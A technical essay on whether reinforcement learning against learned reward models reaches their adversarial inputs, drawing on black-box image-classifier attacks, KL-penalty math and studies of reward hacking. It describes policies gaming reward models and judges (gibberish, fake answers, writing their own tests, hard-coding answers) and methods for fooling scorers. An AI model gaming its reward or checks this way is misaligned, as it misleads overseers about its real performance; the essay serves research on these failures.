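# Whether policy optimization can reach the adversarial inputs of a learned objective

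## What does it mean for a policy to reach an adversarial input?

A learned objective is a trained neural network whose score an optimizer tries to maximize. Engineers use one when they cannot write the goal as a rule. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or for a photograph that contains a dog, but people can label examples, and a network can learn from the labels to score new cases. Classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and verifiers, which check whether an answer is correct, can both serve as learned objectives. Each network approximates a standard, usually human judgment, and gets some inputs badly wrong. An adversarial input is one that the network scores far higher than the standard would.

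The learned objective behind most chatbots is a reward model, a network that scores how good a response is. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) describes the usual way to train one. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training then adjusts the network to minimize −log σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where R is the score, x the prompt, y₁ the response people picked, y₂ the one they rejected, and σ a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. This quantity gets smaller as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. The formula uses only pairs that someone compared, but the trained network can score any text.

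The policy is the model trained on this number. Given a prompt, it assigns probabilities to possible outputs. The starting policy, before reinforcement learning, is usually already a fluent language model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which the policy samples some responses, the reward model scores them, and an update shifts the policy's probabilities. The update rule is usually a policy gradient, which makes each sampled response more probable in proportion to its score. Most set-ups also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting policy.

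If this loop runs far enough, the score can keep rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned in training to score apologies highly. Robots trained on learned visual rewards have similar problems. *CriticHack* (2026) cites work in which a robotic reward model passed attempts that had handled the wrong object. These errors arise because a reward model is trained on one set of prompts and responses, and the policy produces a different set as it improves. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, good accuracy on the first set does not guarantee accuracy on the second.

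### The attack on image classifiers

Research on adversarial inputs started with photographs. Training an image classifier usually means holding the images fixed and adjusting the network's weights until the labels are correct. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) instead held the weights fixed and adjusted the image, looking for the smallest change that would make the network return a wrong label of their choosing. The altered photographs looked the same to a person, but the network labeled every example printed in the paper as an ostrich.

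A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, cut the search to a single step. Their method uses the gradient of the network's error with respect to the image to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the error, then moves every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. On one photograph, a step about the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image changed the label. On handwritten digits, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of 0.25 raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9 percent.

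Gradient attacks of this sort need two privileges. The attacker reads the derivative of the score, and the attacker may set every pixel independently.

Defenses have not eliminated adversarial inputs. The talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* recounts how a one-character edit broke a defense published at a leading security conference. Following the gradient in the usual direction made the defended model more accurate, so the speaker flipped the sign, and accuracy dropped from 92 percent on clean images to 5 percent under attack. Image classifiers are the case researchers have studied most, so it seems safe to assume that other learned objectives have adversarial inputs too. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, assumes this of every current system that does a non-trivial task.

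### A scorer with 10,000 inputs

The arithmetic behind the one-step attack also applies to a linear scorer, which is much simpler than a neural network. A linear scorer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs and every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. Raising each input by 0.01 where the weight is positive, and lowering it by 0.01 where the weight is negative, adds 0.001 per input to the score, or 10 in total. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general formula, in which a step of size ε on each of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m, moves the score by ε·m·n. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs even though the step on each one stays tiny.

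Suppose instead that a coin flip decides the sign of each change. The contributions then sum to zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1, a hundredth of what the informed attacker gets. Even the best of a million random attempts would move the score by only about 0.5.

Another attacker can choose among only twenty fixed patterns, each of which raises or lowers every input by 0.01. If the patterns are unrelated to the weights, the best of the twenty moves the score by about 0.2. If one pattern matches the sign of the weights on 60 percent of the inputs, it moves the score by 2. The scorer is the same in both cases, and so is the input that would raise the score by 10. The attacker's gain therefore depends on how well the available patterns line up with the scorer's errors, and roughly the same is true of a policy that writes English.

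*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves linearly between an image and its attacked version, and found significantly more non-linearity in the attack direction than in a random one. The toy scorer therefore should not be taken as an explanation of why neural networks fail. But chosen changes also do more damage than random ones of the same size in real networks, whatever the cause. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51 percent correctly. Changes about a sixteenth of that size, chosen by optimization, reduced its accuracy to zero.

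### Existing and reachable

Whether a learned objective has adversarial inputs depends only on the objective, but whether training reaches them also depends on the policy, the optimizer and the budget. An input is reachable if training with a given combination of these can lead the policy to produce it with noticeable probability. An exploit is an adversarial input, or a family of them, that a policy has come to produce.

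Szegedy and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2013. They described their altered images as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. They guessed that such inputs lie close to virtually every test image but almost never appear in a test set, and said they had no good idea how often these inputs occur.

*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Su and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition for policies, in which a successful response is available to training only if it is likely enough to appear within a fixed number of samples. In one experiment, the researchers trained a language model on mathematics and then tested how well it followed instructions. The share of single attempts that passed rose by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts passed fell by 9.8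 points. The policy may still be able to write a passing response to those lost prompts, but too rarely for training to pick it up. The study concerns wanted behavior and rule-based checkers, with one training run per configuration, but the same way of counting should work for an exploit.

Bukharin and colleagues give the clearest numbers on exploits themselves. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment to label data for a smaller one. They then trained a policy against the small model in the ordinary way for 150 steps, though quality had peaked at step 50. The small model wrongly preferred this policy's responses on about 8 percent of 128 prompts. They also trained a policy to find flaws by rewarding responses that the small model scored well and a second reward model scored badly, and it succeeded on 99 percent. Some of the gap comes from picking the best of several attempts.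 On a stricter count, which also requires the response to be far worse than the starting policy's typical output, the flaw-seeking policy succeeded on 93 percent with its filtering step and 73 percent without it, while the ordinary policy succeeded on 3 percent.

Human judges saw the same pattern with three widely used reward models. Ordinary training that ran too long exploited flaws in the reward model on 18 to 24 percent of prompts, while the flaw-seeking policy did so on 79 to 100 percent. Reinforcement learning on a language model could therefore reach these flaws, but ordinary training reached only a minority of them. Many of the oddities it produced were mild, such as excessive formatting on an otherwise good answer.

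### Two opposed expectations

People who think about training against learned objectives tend to start from one of two expectations. The first is that training against a model is itself an attack on it. The FAR.AI essay describes an "inherently adversarial relationship" between a system and the overseer whose output it learns to maximize, because fooling the overseer is one way to score well. The optimizer need not be sophisticated, since the algorithms that generate adversarial inputs are often far simpler than the networks they defeat. The second expectation is that ordinary training never reaches the regions that attackers find. On this view, an attack on an image searches a vast space for a strange point, while a policy stays near what it already writes, and the objective's errors on outputs the policy never samples cannot affect its training.

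Both have support beyond intuition. The first is supported by overoptimization, which researchers have measured many times, although the essay acknowledges that its own risk ratings are subjective. It also grants that an overseer that keeps learning from fresh human feedback has some chance to correct itself. The second is supported by a theorem. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) compares training on a flawed reward with training on the true one, where the two disagree only on outputs that the starting policy almost never produces. It proves that the two policies stay close throughout training. One might expect this when the policy learns from samples, because it would hardly ever draw those outputs. The result also holds when the update takes every possible output into account, because each output's effect on the policy scales with its own probability.

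However, the theorem covers only a simplified policy with a single prompt, and it requires the exploit's starting probability to be below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with the length of training. It is therefore of little use for long runs or for exploits that were fairly likely at the outset. The first expectation also doesn't predict which flaws a given run will find. To judge whether a particular policy will reach a particular flaw, a reader has to consider four things.

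### What decides reachability

The first is what the optimizer learns from the objective. A gradient attack on the linear scorer finds all 10,000 signs in one computation. An attacker who sees only scores but can edit freely could recover the same signs by changing one input at a time, with about 10,000 queries. Policy optimization also sees only scores, and a single score for a whole response doesn't show which words earned it. This increases the number of queries it needs but may not limit it much otherwise. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used only returned scores to train a model whose gibberish averaged 43.8 on a leading reward model, against 17.5 for answers by GPT-5.

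The range of outputs available to the policy matters as much. A program that edits an image can set any pixel to any value, but a robot has to move real objects in front of a camera, a Go player has to make legal moves, and a language model submits words. Zhang and colleagues got their gibberish by running the policy's text through a fixed scrambling of the vocabulary before scoring it, so their policy could submit strings that an ordinary chatbot would hardly ever write.

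Whether training reaches an exploit also depends on how probable the exploit is under the starting policy. A model that already writes polite English will sometimes apologize, so if the reward model overrates apologies, training can amplify them from the first batch. A string of random characters that scores even higher may never appear. Shang and colleagues prove that policy gradient can stall for an arbitrarily long time around a likely output with a middling score while a better but rarer one goes unused. Their result concerns good outputs, but the same mechanism should favor common exploits over rarer, higher-scoring ones. A low starting probability doesn't rule an output out, however. Wei and colleagues found that training mostly reorders options that the starting policy already ranked near the top, yet in one case the favored first token of a response had begun with an average probability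 of only 0.4 percent.

The last factor is how much optimization the trainers apply and how heavily they penalize drift. The policies that Bukharin and colleagues trained in the ordinary way performed best after 50 steps and showed exploits by step 150. Zhang and colleagues turned off the KL penalty for their attack, which most chatbot trainers would not do. A strong penalty discourages wanted changes as well as unwanted ones. When Wei and colleagues trained a mathematics model to follow instructions, the largest penalty they tried preserved most of its mathematical skill but produced the smallest gains in following instructions.

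## Can an optimizer that sees only scores find adversarial inputs?

Yes, attackers have done this to large image classifiers since at least 2017. They have often had to work without the derivative of the score, because the owners of commercial classifiers do not publish their weights. Policy optimization does not use that derivative either, and one of the main attack methods is a form of policy gradient, though it goes by another name.

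### One formula with two uses

The policy gradient comes first. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives to output y, θ the policy's weights, and R(y) the score. Training tries to raise the expected score, which is the sum of π(y)·R(y) over all outputs. A change in θ changes only the probabilities, so the gradient of this sum is the sum of R(y)·∇π(y). Nobody can add up every possible output, but a rule for the derivative of a logarithm offers a way around this. It gives ∇π(y) = π(y)·∇log π(y), and substituting that turns the sum into an average over outputs that the policy draws itself:

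∇(expected score) = E[ R(y) · ∇log π(y) ]

The trainer estimates this average from samples. The only derivative in the formula is that of the policy's log-probability, which the trainer can compute because it has access to the policy's parameters. R enters only as a number that multiplies this derivative.

The attacker has an image x made of d pixel values, and can submit any image and read the score that comes back. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, submit noisy copies of the image. Each copy is x + s·u, where u is fresh Gaussian noise on every pixel and s is a small noise scale. They multiply each score by the noise that produced it, average, and divide by s:

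estimated gradient = average of R(x + s·u) · u / s

Copies in which the noise happened to brighten the right pixels score higher, so their noise counts for more in the average.

The two formulas are the same if the noisy copies are treated as the outputs of a policy, a Gaussian centred on x whose only adjustable parameters are the pixel values of x. The log-probability of a copy y is −|y − x|²/(2s²) plus a constant, and its derivative with respect to x is (y − x)/s². Since y − x is s·u, the derivative equals u/s. Substituting u/s for ∇log π(y) in the first formula gives the second.

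*Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (Qiu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gradient estimator attackers most often use is identical to REINFORCE, the classic policy gradient method, with the clean image's score as its baseline. (Zeroth-order optimization means optimizing a function from its values alone, and a baseline is a constant subtracted from every score.) Subtracting the clean image's score means that each query gives a slope, (R(x + s·u) − R(x))/s, along one random direction u. Because the noise averages to zero, the subtraction does not bias the estimate, but it can greatly reduce the variance. If the clean image scores 40 and the perturbations change that by a tenth of a point, the formula without a baseline multiplies every random pattern by about 40 and relies on the patterns to cancel. With the baseline, it multiplies them by only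 about a tenth. The estimators for other kinds of noise, including changing one pixel at a time, also match REINFORCE up to a constant factor. Qiu and colleagues call the connection previously unrecognized, which seems a little strong, because Ilyas and colleagues had already derived their estimator by the same logarithm step and had adapted it from a paper on evolution strategies as an alternative to reinforcement learning.

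Both methods also climb the average score of their samples, which amounts to a smoothed version of the score around the current position. A spike much narrower than the noise scale barely moves that average. For a policy, the range of responses it tends to write plays the role of the noise scale, so an exploit that depends on one exact string should be harder to climb toward than one with many near variants that also score well.

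### What it costs to work without the gradient

An attacker who compares the scores of two images that differ along one random direction learns the slope only in that direction. For an image with d values, the squared slopes along d perpendicular directions add up to the squared length of the gradient, so a random direction accounts for 1/d of that squared length on average. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so one comparison accounts for less than a thousandth of one percent on average. Measuring the slope at every value, with two queries for each, would take 301,056 queries.

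*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) calculates that estimating a single gradient for Inception-v3, which classifies photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, takes 536,406 queries at tens of milliseconds each. An attack may need hundreds of gradients. If score-only attacks really required that many queries, they would be impractical on large images.

The calculation is correct, but an attacker can do well with a very poor estimate of the gradient. Using k random directions captures about k/d of the gradient's squared length, and therefore about √(k/d) of its length. The gain in score is proportional to the captured length, so 1% of the queries needed for the full gradient gives roughly a tenth of the gain.

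The linear scorer from the previous section has 10,000 inputs and a best possible gain of 10. An attacker who tries 100 random perturbations on it and averages them as above will get the sign of the weight right on about 54 percent of the inputs. Moving each input by 0.01 in the estimated direction then adds about 0.8 to the score, whereas picking the best of a million random perturbations of the same size added only about 0.5. Averaging does better because it uses the result of every query, including those that scored badly, while picking the best uses only one. Policy gradients likewise learn from every sampled output, whereas in best-of-n sampling a trainer draws n outputs and keeps only the one that scores highest.

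An image classifier also has far more inputs than the toy scorer, so a small share of the total gain can be enough to change the label. Ilyas and colleagues estimated each gradient from 50 queries by adding and subtracting each of 25 random patterns. By the square-root rule, the component of such an estimate along the true gradient is only about one percent of the estimate's length. The attack still works because it takes a couple of hundred such steps, over which these small components add up and the errors mostly cancel.

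### How attackers cut the query count

A second way to reduce the number of queries is to search a smaller space. Chen and colleagues estimated slopes one pixel value at a time, in batches of 128, on a coarse 32 by 32 pattern that they then enlarged to cover the photograph. This reduced the number of variables from 268,203 to 3,072. They got Inception-v3 to mislabel 88.9 percent of 150 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories. They estimated at most 192,000 slopes per image, or about 384,000 queries. An attack that used the gradient succeeded on every image and changed the pictures about a third as much.

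With the coarse pattern, Chen and colleagues could not make the classifier mislabel a photograph of a bagel at all. They then tried the harder task of getting the label "grand piano", to which the classifier had given a probability of 0.0006 percent. They started with the coarse pattern and refined it in stages to 128 by 128 pixels, using more queries on the regions that had already changed most. The attack succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or nearly four million queries, but failed without the refinement. The classifier had the flaw from the start, but the patterns available at first could not exploit it.

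A year later Ilyas and colleagues sharply reduced the number of queries needed by using the Gaussian estimator. They attacked the same classifier on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, picked a random wrong label for each, and let no pixel value change by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack produced the chosen label on 99.2 percent of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries. That is about one query for every 23 pixel values, even though forcing a chosen label is harder than causing any error.

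An attacker who sees only the top label and its score, rather than the full set of scores, can start with a picture that already has the target label and blend in the original photograph step by step, keeping the label throughout. This succeeded on 93.6 percent of images, with a median of 49,624 queries. A variant of the attack caused Google's commercial image-labelling service to label a photograph of skiers as a dog with a score of 91 percent.

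The hardest case gives the attacker only the label. The attack replaces the missing score with how often the target label survives small random changes to the image, which turns a yes-or-no answer into a graded one. It worked on 90 of 100 images and took a median of 2.7 million queries, more than 200 times as many as with scores. Reinforcement learning against a verifier that returns only pass or fail relies on the same conversion, since the share of a policy's samples that pass is a graded signal.

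All of these attacks estimate slopes, which is a weakness where the score is jagged. *NATTACK* (2019) reports that the Gaussian estimator's success varied between networks, probably because some are not smooth enough for it to be stable. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not estimate slopes. It starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each pushed to the limit of the allowed change. It then repeatedly picks a random square, shifts its colour by the maximum in a random direction, and keeps the change only if the score improves. The squares shrink over time. Networks that process images through small sliding filters are especially sensitive to stripes and squares, so most of the method's efficiency comes from using these shapes. When the aim was any wrong label on ImageNet, it needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries than the best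 earlier attack of its kind, and on some standard benchmarks it beat attacks that read the gradient.

Recent work has started to use reinforcement learning techniques in these attacks. Qiu and colleagues use an average of recent scores as the baseline instead of the clean image's score, and they reuse earlier queries in later estimates, as reinforcement learning reuses past experience. Their method converged faster than other slope-estimating methods, both on image attacks and on fine-tuning language models without computing gradients.

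### A policy as the attacker

The Gaussian "policy" is a policy only in a formal sense, because it is fitted from scratch for each image. *Adversarial Agents* (Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network policy that carries what it learns from one image to the next. The network takes as input an image from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 images in ten classes, together with the target classifier's output. At each step it chooses three of the image's 3,072 pixel values and changes each by at most 0.01. Its reward is the drop in the classifier's confidence in the correct label. It was trained with PPO, a common policy gradient method, over 5,000 attacks on a classifier with 95.67 percent accuracy.

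One version of the agent had to keep the total change to an image within a fixed limit. Before training, it fooled the classifier on 59.1 percent of images, using a median of 1,001 queries when it succeeded. After training, it fooled the classifier on 75.0 percent, with a median of 554 queries. It did equally well on images it had never trained on. In a second version, larger changes reduced the agent's reward, and its success rate rose with training from 60.7 to 86.6 percent.

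An untrained agent that changes pixels roughly at random already succeeds three times in five, because the set-up keeps a change only when it lowers the classifier's confidence. Much of the attack is therefore random search of the Square Attack kind, and reinforcement learning improves the choice of which changes to try. By the end of training, the agents succeeded 82.2 percent of the time, against 69.1 percent for Square Attack. However, they used a median of 831 queries against Square Attack's 784, and that comparison leaves out the several million queries used in training (5,000 attacks at roughly a thousand queries each). The two methods also had somewhat different limits on how far they could change an image, though the average change was about the same.

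Still, the agent's weights are shared across images, so what it learned from one picture helped it with the next, including pictures outside the training set. A score-only optimizer can therefore learn a general way to find a network's errors. Access to more than the score speeds up training. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) trained policies to beat fixed opponents at simulated football. Policies that could read the opponent's internal activations did as well after 5 million steps as ordinary ones did after 50 million.

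### When the gradient attack fails

A 2026 study gives good reason to doubt that an attacker with the gradient always finds adversarial inputs at least as well as one without it. A policy may therefore find adversarial inputs to a learned objective even when a gradient attack has failed.

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to train the target instead of the attacker. Their classifier samples a label for each training image and earns a reward of 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. They compared it with a classifier of the same design trained on the correct labels in the ordinary way. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images each classifier still labelled correctly.

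| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Standard gradient attack | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| Stronger gradient attack | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack, scores only | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Images made to fool the ordinary classifier | 5.8% | 8.3% |

The reinforcement-learned classifier looks eleven times as robust as the ordinary one under the standard attack, but its advantage is about one point under the stronger attack, which adapts as it runs. The ordinary classifier did worse against the standard attack than against the stronger one, which suggests that the attacks ran with different limits, so it is safe to compare the two classifiers only within a row.

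For the last row, Zou and colleagues used the standard gradient attack with the same limit on the total change to make images that fool the ordinary classifier, then showed them to the other classifier. Its accuracy fell to 8.3 percent, so images that would fool it existed within the limit at which the direct attack had failed on more than half of the test set.

The researchers also looked at why the attack had failed. Against the ordinary classifier, the gradient pointed in much the same direction from one step to the next, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Against the reinforcement-learned classifier, the similarity was low and sometimes around −0.2, so successive steps partly undid each other, and the gradient was about a sixth as large. This is called gradient masking, in which the gradient becomes useless to an attacker but the classifier's errors remain. An attack that uses only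 the sign of each gradient component was barely affected. At one common setting, it reduced accuracy to 15.8 percent for the reinforcement-learned classifier and 13.4 percent for the ordinary one. Adding attacked images to the training helped more broadly. With them, the reinforcement-learned classifier kept 32.4 percent accuracy under Square Attack, and the ordinary one kept 19.6 percent.

These classifiers are small, so their percentages can't be assumed to hold for reward models. But a failed gradient attack on a reward model may likewise mean either that the model has few flaws or only that its gradients are misleading. Policy optimization doesn't use those gradients, so it can in principle reach errors that a standard gradient attack misses.

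### Pixels and shared weights

The lesson for policy optimization is that finding adversarial inputs does not require gradients. An optimizer that receives one number per attempt can find them in a space of hundreds of thousands of dimensions, and attackers have cut the number of attempts needed by a factor of thirty or more since 2017. Zhang and colleagues' high-scoring gibberish suggests that the same holds for language scorers when the attacker may submit any string.

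The attacker's freedom to edit any pixel carries over much less well to language models. The Gaussian "policy" has separate parameters for each image, and those parameters are the image. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes one rewarded response more probable also changes its responses to other prompts, often in a similar direction. This means training cannot easily tailor a different strange string to each prompt, as an attacker tailors noise to each photograph. But if a habit such as heavy formatting raises the reward slightly on thousands of prompts, the updates from all of those prompts push the weights in the same direction. Policies will therefore probably find broad flaws of this kind first. Domico and colleagues' agent, which did as well on new pictures as on old ones, is consistent with this.

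The number of queries also differs, since Ilyas and colleagues used 11,550 on a single image, while a training run usually samples a handful of responses per prompt at a time. Adding noise to an image nearly always gives the optimizer some slope to follow, but a response that the policy never writes receives no score.

The KL penalty is perhaps the sharpest difference between the image attacks and language-model training. The KL divergence between a Gaussian centred on the original image x and one centred on an altered image x′ is |x′ − x|²/(2s²), where s is the noise scale. Ilyas and colleagues used a noise scale of 0.001 and let each of 268,203 pixel values move by 0.05. An image at that limit has a KL divergence of about 335 million nats (the usual unit) from the start. Their first step alone, which moves each value by 0.01, adds about 13 million. The score they were raising was a probability,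 which cannot rise by more than 1, so a KL penalty with even a minute weight would have stopped the attack at once. With a noise scale fifty times larger, the divergence at the limit would still be about 134,000 nats. People can hardly see such a change in a photograph, but the starting policy would essentially never produce the altered image. The image attacks work because they have no penalty on that divergence, which most trainers of language models do include.

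## How improbable can an exploit be before training never finds it?

A policy gradient update uses only the responses that the policy samples, so a response's score has no effect on training until that response is sampled. Its probability may still drift before then, because all responses depend on the same weights, but the drift doesn't depend on its score. Training therefore can't reinforce an exploit until the policy samples it, and one sample usually isn't enough.

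### How many samples a run draws

A run with 64 prompts per step, 8 responses per prompt and 1,000 steps draws 512,000 samples. An output with a probability of one in a million per sample has about a 40 percent chance of appearing at least once during the run. For an output with a probability of one in a billion, the chance is about one in 2,000.

Each update is also small. If every rewarded sample of an exploit raises its odds by half a percent, the odds double after about 140 rewarded samples. An exploit that starts at one percent turns up five times per step, doubles within 20 steps and dominates the samples after about 40. An exploit that starts at one in a million needs nearly 200,000 steps for its first doubling. The growth rate is proportional to the exploit's current probability, so the time it needs to dominate is inversely proportional to its starting probability. With these numbers,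 only exploits that start above roughly one in 2,500 come to dominate within 1,000 steps.

The half percent is invented, and the real figure depends on the learning rate and other factors. But a recent experiment found the same inverse relation.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The learned objective was a second language model, the judge, which compared each answer with the correct one and accepted or rejected it. Such judges sometimes accept fake answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) had tested such verifiers with 13 types of fake answer, including empty symbols, gibberish and confident claims to be correct. Lyu and colleagues used these and added a response consisting only of an opening phrase such as "Thought process:".

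Without intervention, the policy rarely produced any of the 14 patterns. Only 19 of 174,760 responses matched one. In one training run of 300 steps, five of the 76,800 samples matched a pattern, and no exploit developed. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers, with 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples replaced with each pattern. They then measured how often the new starting policy produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the 256 samples per step to get the expected number of rewarded copies per step, which they call the pattern's exposure.

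An exploit developed in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, meaning the most rewarded copies per step. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six of these runs, and the pattern the policy wrote most often came first in only two. No pattern took hold in these runs with an exposure below 1.92 rewarded copies per step, or about 0.75 percent of all samples. Before an exploit registered, the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded copies of it, and the step at which it registered was nearly inversely proportional to its exposure.

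If an exploit usually needs several hundred rewarded copies, it would have to start at a rate of around one in a thousand samples in a run of 512,000. This estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best, since the experiment used one small policy, short runs, a low learning rate and no KL penalty. Exploits also don't normally arise from planted patterns. In a follow-up, the researchers planted only two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples, and exposure again predicted which pattern won in all six runs.

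How strongly training reinforces an exploit also depends on the other responses to the same prompt. Lyu and colleagues used GRPO, a policy gradient method that scores each response relative to the others in its group. If the judge accepts one response in a group of eight, that response scores about 2.5, but if it accepts six, each scores only about 0.5. An accepted exploit therefore scores much higher on hard problems, where few honest answers succeed. None of the runs on easy problems developed an exploit, even though some patterns there had exposures as high as 9.4.

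Exposure is a better guide to which flaw a policy ends up exploiting within a run than to when this happens. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on coding problems in which the policy could earn full reward by cheating, for example by writing its own tests, and recorded the step at which half of the samples cheated. A policy that cheated more often before training sometimes took much longer to reach that step. The order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of responses per prompt all changed the timing, and more responses per prompt could make it earlier. Choosing the prompt order with a simulator delayed that step by 96.6 percent on average compared with four ordinary orderings. The checkers were fixed rules with planted loopholes, so the timings may not carry over to a reward model.

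Other groups have also found that exploits can be slow to appear. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models learned to cheat on coding problems very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for ways to cheat. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) proposes treating such cheating as a problem of training dynamics as well as badly specified rewards.

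EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes a way to estimate probabilities this small, which are hard to measure by counting samples. The researcher supplies the first few words of a line of reasoning that leads to an exploit and lets the model continue. The researcher then multiplies the probability that the model would have written those words itself by the share of continuations that end in the exploit. If the opening has a probability of one in a million and 30 percent of continuations end in the exploit, the probability of the exploit by this route alone is about 3 in 10 million. Detecting it by plain sampling would take millions of responses.

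### Reaching an unlikely output in stages

So far, we have assumed that an exploit is a fixed output whose probability rises only when it is sampled. But many exploits have milder versions that training can reinforce first.

Suppose a reward model adds a little reward for every apology, and a policy follows each apology with another 10 percent of the time. The chance of ten further apologies in a row is one in ten billion, so no realistic run would sample that at the start. But a response with one extra apology is common and earns slightly more than a response without it, so training makes the policy more likely to follow any apology with another. Once that probability has risen from 10 to 50 percent, the chance of ten in a row is one in 1,024, and a run with 512 samples per step draws such a response about every other step.

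Training can reach an exploit in stages only if each stage scores better than the policy's average response at that time. If two apologies lowered the score and only ten raised it, training would make repeated apologies less likely and never reach ten. Training would also fail to find a string of random characters that scores well only when every character is right. Whether training finds a staged exploit therefore depends much more on the probability of its nearest rewarded variant than on the probability of the finished exploit.

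Lyu and colleagues saw something similar in experiments where they planted one common pattern and one rarer pattern that the judge accepted more often. In three of four runs, the common pattern took hold first and the rarer one later replaced it, although the rarer one had begun with an exposure of only 0.89 to 1.46. Once the common pattern fills most of the samples, the average score rises to that pattern's acceptance rate, and only a pattern with a higher rate still scores above average. In the fourth run, the rarer pattern had vanished from the samples by then, so the common one was not replaced.

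Exploits can also spread from prompt to prompt. In the simulator that Deng and colleagues fitted to their runs, reinforcing a cheat on one problem raises the probability of cheating on others, and some problems have a far stronger effect than others. In one of their settings, sloppy code that happened to pass the visible tests was fairly common and code that hard-coded the expected answers was much rarer, but the hard-coded answers eventually dominated.

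All of this assumes that the policy explores only by sampling from itself. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) found that deliberately seeking responses unlike earlier ones was better than random sampling at finding correct solutions for most pairs of model and task. Adding such a method to training would presumably make exploits easier to find as well.

### When the score hardly varies

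A run can also be slow for reasons unrelated to any particular flaw. Policy gradient training depends on differences between the scores of sampled responses, so it has little to learn from when those differences are tiny. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a lower bound on training time based on this effect in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Let V be the variance of the learned score over the starting policy's own responses, averaged over the training prompts. Training then needs at least a constant times V^(−1/3) to achieve a given gain. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times longer.

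A reward model may rank every pair of responses correctly but give them such similar rewards that training takes arbitrarily longer than it would with a much less accurate model. Razin and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, assuming exact gradients. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, which use sampled gradients, support the conclusion.

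An exploit with starting probability q that scores Δ points above everything else adds only about q·Δ² to the variance, so a one-point lead at a probability of one in a million adds a millionth. A rare exploit therefore barely speeds up its own discovery, and the differences among ordinary responses determine how fast the policy moves. A reward model that separates ordinary responses sharply will probably move a policy further from its starting point in the same number of steps, putting more new outputs within reach, both good and bad. Razin and colleagues also prove that one reward model can produce high variance for one policy and low variance for another, so two companies that train against the same reward model may find different flaws in it.

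### What the KL penalty allows

To see what the KL penalty does to a rare exploit, write π₀ for the starting policy, π for the policy in training, R for the score and β for the weight of the penalty. The objective is then

average of R(y) − β · KL(π, π₀), with KL(π, π₀) = average of log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where both averages run over outputs y drawn from π. At the best possible policy, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot help, so R(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every output. Solving for π(y) gives

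π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( R(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

If an exploit scores Δ above everything else, the formula multiplies its odds by exp(Δ/β). An exploit with starting probability q therefore reaches even odds when Δ is about β·log(1/q). With β at 0.1, an exploit that starts at one in a million needs a lead of 1.4 points, and one that starts at one in a trillion needs 2.8. The penalty is small for outputs that are merely rare, but large for strings of near-random characters, which have log-probabilities in the negative hundreds or thousands.

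The formula gives the result of perfect optimization, but a run that learns from samples may stop far short of it. With the same β, an exploit with an initial probability of one in a billion and a reward three points higher than the alternatives would almost completely dominate the optimal policy. A run of 512,000 samples would still almost certainly never sample it, unless training could reach it by first reinforcing milder, more probable versions.

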